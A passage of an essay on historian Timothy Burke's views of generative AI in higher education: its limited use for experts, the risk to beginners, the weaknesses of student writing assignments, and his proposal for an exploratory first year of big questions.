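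Burke's argument applies even to a perfect AI summary, because the historian would still miss the reading during which her questions change. But it has little force against more modest uses. Nobody can read everything in a large archive, and a program can find the relevant pages for the historian to interpret. Burke's study of soap, for example, relied partly on advertisements in old newspapers, which a program could help to find.

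Burke thinks AI can help people who already know a great deal. He points out that the same was true of older tools. A reader needed some idea of what she was looking for to use a card catalogue, and even when Google's search was at its best, people had to know enough to improve their keywords after each attempt. He describes the real uses of AI as extensions of skills that take years to develop.

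Emily Gasser, a linguist at Swarthmore, disagrees even with this. In The Phoenix's *Office Hours* (2025), a column of faculty opinions, she argued that a scholar has to check everything an LLM produces, from facts to citations. In her view, people who know enough to check an answer didn't need to ask for it, and everyone else can't trust it. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so AI can still be useful to experts. A historian who has never heard of a source can look it up once a chatbot has named it, and soon learn whether it exists and whether it helps. Gasser's argument applies much better to beginners, and she and Burke agree about them.

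Burke is most concerned about beginners. He writes that the rush to put AI into everything is "brutally short-circuiting" the ways people learn enough to use it properly. In his view, promoters are pushing it on people who cannot yet tell knowledge from slop, the careless AI-made material he expects to fill databases and archives. He compares these promoters to the people who predicted in the 1990s that digital technology would create political and economic utopias.

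Burke was right to expect slop. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, Blevins found that anyone who searched YouTube in December 2025 for a historical event and limited the results to the past year would soon come across AI-generated videos. Blevins thought historians should take notice because social and video networks had become Americans' most popular source of news. YouTube is not a research archive, though, so the videos confirm only part of Burke's prediction.

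The gravest risk Burke warns of in his AI essays is that people will not understand the damage to learning until it is too late to undo. In 2016 he had imagined a machine that carried out human policies without restraint, but in these essays he does not discuss AI safety in that sense or ask governments to regulate the companies.

### What AI revealed about teaching

*Academia: The Questions Are Big! It's the Curricula That Got Small* is Burke's response to a 2025 white paper by T. J. Kalaitzidis of Brown University, *How Generative AI Fixes What Higher Education Broke*. Burke was not convinced that AI is the fix, but he accepted that it exposes what was already broken. He argued that even professors who are certain AI has nothing to offer must deal with those weaknesses. He admitted that this was hard to do while the federal government was attacking universities, and compared it to boarding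 up the windows against zombies while sending someone to the basement to investigate a noise.

Student writing is his main example. Burke once sat on a committee that made Swarthmore's students take writing-focused courses, and he came to feel that most professors used writing as a "wheel of pain" to force students to do the reading, rather than to make them think or communicate. He asks colleagues to recall the papers students wrote twenty years ago and say honestly whether the students learned much from writing them. He thinks AI is partly a punishment for putting off that question. Computer science departments have a similar problem if they never worked out what students learn from coding besides how to make a computer do things.

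The political scientist Warren Snead, writing in the same column in The Phoenix as Gasser, defended the essay. He said the finished paper matters less than the struggle to state an idea clearly, much as the value of exercise lies in doing it. He cited early research in which people who wrote with AI showed less brain activity. This is some evidence that AI removes the struggle, but not of how much students gained from the ordinary assignments Burke had in mind. Burke offers only his own experience on that point. Snead's and Burke's views are compatible, since writing an essay may be a good way to learn even if most professors set poor assignments.

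Kalaitzidis's larger complaint is that universities promise exploration but reward recall, so successful students "understand the game and play it well". Burke agrees and also criticizes "critical thinking", the skill professors most often say they teach. He thinks the phrase is either hopelessly vague or a way for professors to flatter themselves, because few he has known constantly question their own authority. Anyone who did would be exhausted, and would qualify every statement until nothing was left of it. Colleges also talk as if new students were already doing the most advanced kinds of thinking, which most reach only near the end of four years. Kalaitzidis thinks AI alarms so many teachers because it is very good at the repetition and compliance that courses reward.

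Some professors have responded by trying harder to catch cheats, creating what Kalaitzidis calls an "academic police state". Burke thinks professors at large universities already know they cannot stop the cheating. A course with 750 students cannot weed out the weak ones if all of them can have ChatGPT do their work. He blames the course, and its place in the curriculum, more than the students or the software.

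He also objects to other kinds of policing. In *Academia: Surveillance and In Loco Parentis*, apparently from late 2025, he describes how colleges built up systems of cameras, data collection and rules from the early 2010s. Students whose parents had constantly watched them rarely minded, and some activists wanted administrators to use their power against bullying and discrimination. Burke argues that colleges now monitor students chiefly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that the Trump administration has found the same systems useful for attacking colleges. He wants colleges to know less about their students and trust them more. A reader replied that he had missed a stronger cause, which is that selective colleges feel obliged to make every student succeed.

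The essay is not about AI, and Burke does not say what a professor should do when a student abuses that trust by handing in a chatbot's work. One way to avoid the problem is to have students draft their papers in class. According to The Phoenix, his colleague Yi Hsuan Huang, who teaches a politics course on AI, does this and then has students ask AI for the same essay and compare the two. She says students who know enough to write a first draft notice that the AI version lacks the voice they want.

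Burke's own remedies are similar in spirit. He recommends changing what students write, giving more weight to what they learn in live discussion, teaching through questions, and building a syllabus around a broad topic rather than mastery of a discipline. He concedes that this requires very small classes and a curriculum in which courses need not be standardised or follow a fixed sequence. Unlike Swarthmore, most universities cannot offer these conditions.

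Gilman expects the rest of higher education to move in the same direction. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) summarises his *Chronicle of Higher Education* essay, in which he declares the term paper dead as a way of assessing students. He would replace it with oral examinations, structured debates and records of how students reached their decisions, and one of his models is the seminar at small liberal arts colleges. He predicts more demand for professors because such teaching takes so much labour. But there may be nobody willing to pay for them, and Burke's friends tell him that his own plans would cost too much.

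Others see no need for a redesign. In spring 2026 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) published an essay whose author argued that professors could keep largely the same methods and goals with a few adjustments. The author thought administrators and faculty had overreacted to AI, as they had to earlier predictions of a transformation in higher education. Such adjustments may be enough for someone who already teaches a small seminar with discussion and drafts, but they do not help the instructor with 750 students or answer Burke's complaint that many of the old methods were poor before AI arrived.

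In an autumn 2025 poll of Swarthmore faculty, reported by The Phoenix, 47 per cent said they permitted AI with limits and 33 per cent banned it. The college gave people on campus access to tools such as Google Gemini and NotebookLM. Burke does not discuss these arrangements, but he says that many of the people selling AI to universities in general have no interest in better education and only want to make its present failings "cheaper and more efficient".

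### A first year of questions

Kalaitzidis wants students to learn through problems, research and apprenticeship, with AI as a "thought partner". Burke objects that this kind of learning is very hard for people who know little. An apprentice spends years on tedious basic tasks before anyone lets her experiment with expensive materials. Learning brain surgery by experimenting with a scalpel would take decades. A university has about four years to pass on the knowledge of many generations, so it cannot let students discover everything for themselves.

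A personal mentor for life might solve this problem. Burke imagines a professorial Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience in the Disney film. He says human mentors would be impractical, and that an LLM could not do the job now or in any short-term future he can imagine. In *An AI University would be great*, the economist Joshua Gans quotes a writer who says it is a fantasy to believe that AI cannot advise or mentor students. That writer's evidence is that AI already helps design cars and discover drugs, which has little to do with mentoring.

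Burke gives no real argument either, beyond saying that this is not what LLMs are or do. His prediction was risky, because the agents that Generative History describes can already work through long tasks with little supervision. It is no longer safe to assume that software could not follow a student's progress and suggest what to do next. It is harder to know whether students would learn well from such software. Breen, who is more impressed by AI than Burke is, wrote a newsletter about a study mode that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT, with the subtitle "Serious learning requires friction, frustration... and other humans".

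Burke also distrusts Kalaitzidis's practical advice to teach students "literacy" in AI so that they can decide for themselves how to use it. He has seen educational technology promoted this way before. When people cannot agree on whether a tool is any good, they settle on teaching students about it, and it becomes part of the curriculum. Such courses also go out of date, and he says some teachers of "media literacy" are still describing the internet of the 1990s. He jokes that Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, more or less persuades himself to become literate in murder. The joke goes too far, because Burke accepts that more people need to understand AI so that they do not mistake it for something else. His point about courses going out of date is a better reason to keep such teaching short.

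Burke would instead start the reform by devoting the first year of college to large questions that arise from being alive, which students would discuss before any discipline had narrowed them. The professor would not be an expert on all of them but could eventually show students where people work on each one. Students would then choose the question that interested them most and the approach that seemed most promising, and study it in depth. He pictures the degree as an hourglass, wide at the start and end and narrow in the middle.

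Burke does not want a Great Books course like the ones at Columbia or St. John's College, in which everyone reads a set list of classic texts. He argues that those courses also tell students in advance what matters, and that their teachers seldom welcome doubts about the list. He once suggested to a scholar that a young woman might read Augustine's *Confessions* differently from a young man, and the scholar did not seem to appreciate it.

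His argument about apprenticeship raises a problem for this plan. If exploration is hard without knowledge, the first year seems the wrong time for it. Burke answers that any eighteen-year-old has lived long enough to begin saying something about such questions, with a skilled teacher's help. One reader of the essay commented that students invited to challenge a field's accepted views usually produce something like the phlogiston theory of fire, which chemists gave up long ago. This is a fair warning about the later years of a degree, but it matters less in a first year whose purpose is to find out what to study.

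Burke has made similar proposals before, and polite listeners always tell him that too few professors could teach such a program and that no college could afford it. He thinks AI might change that because it is fashionable. He would be tempted to accept what he calls "a deal with the devil" if colleges could sell an exploratory year to the public by attaching AI to it, and if they stopped using AI merely to save time.

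Burke tried out the idea by asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the ten most interesting questions to think about. The list began with "What is consciousness?" and "How should we live together?" He considered them good questions, though he could see how they were banal or badly put. He then asked Claude to object to each one, and thought that some of the objections could also move a discussion forward.

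In the hype essay Burke had said that AI was not a tool for beginners, but here he would use it with first-year students. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because nobody in his seminar would rely on Claude for facts. Its ten questions would not have to be the best ones either, since the teacher and students would then argue about them.
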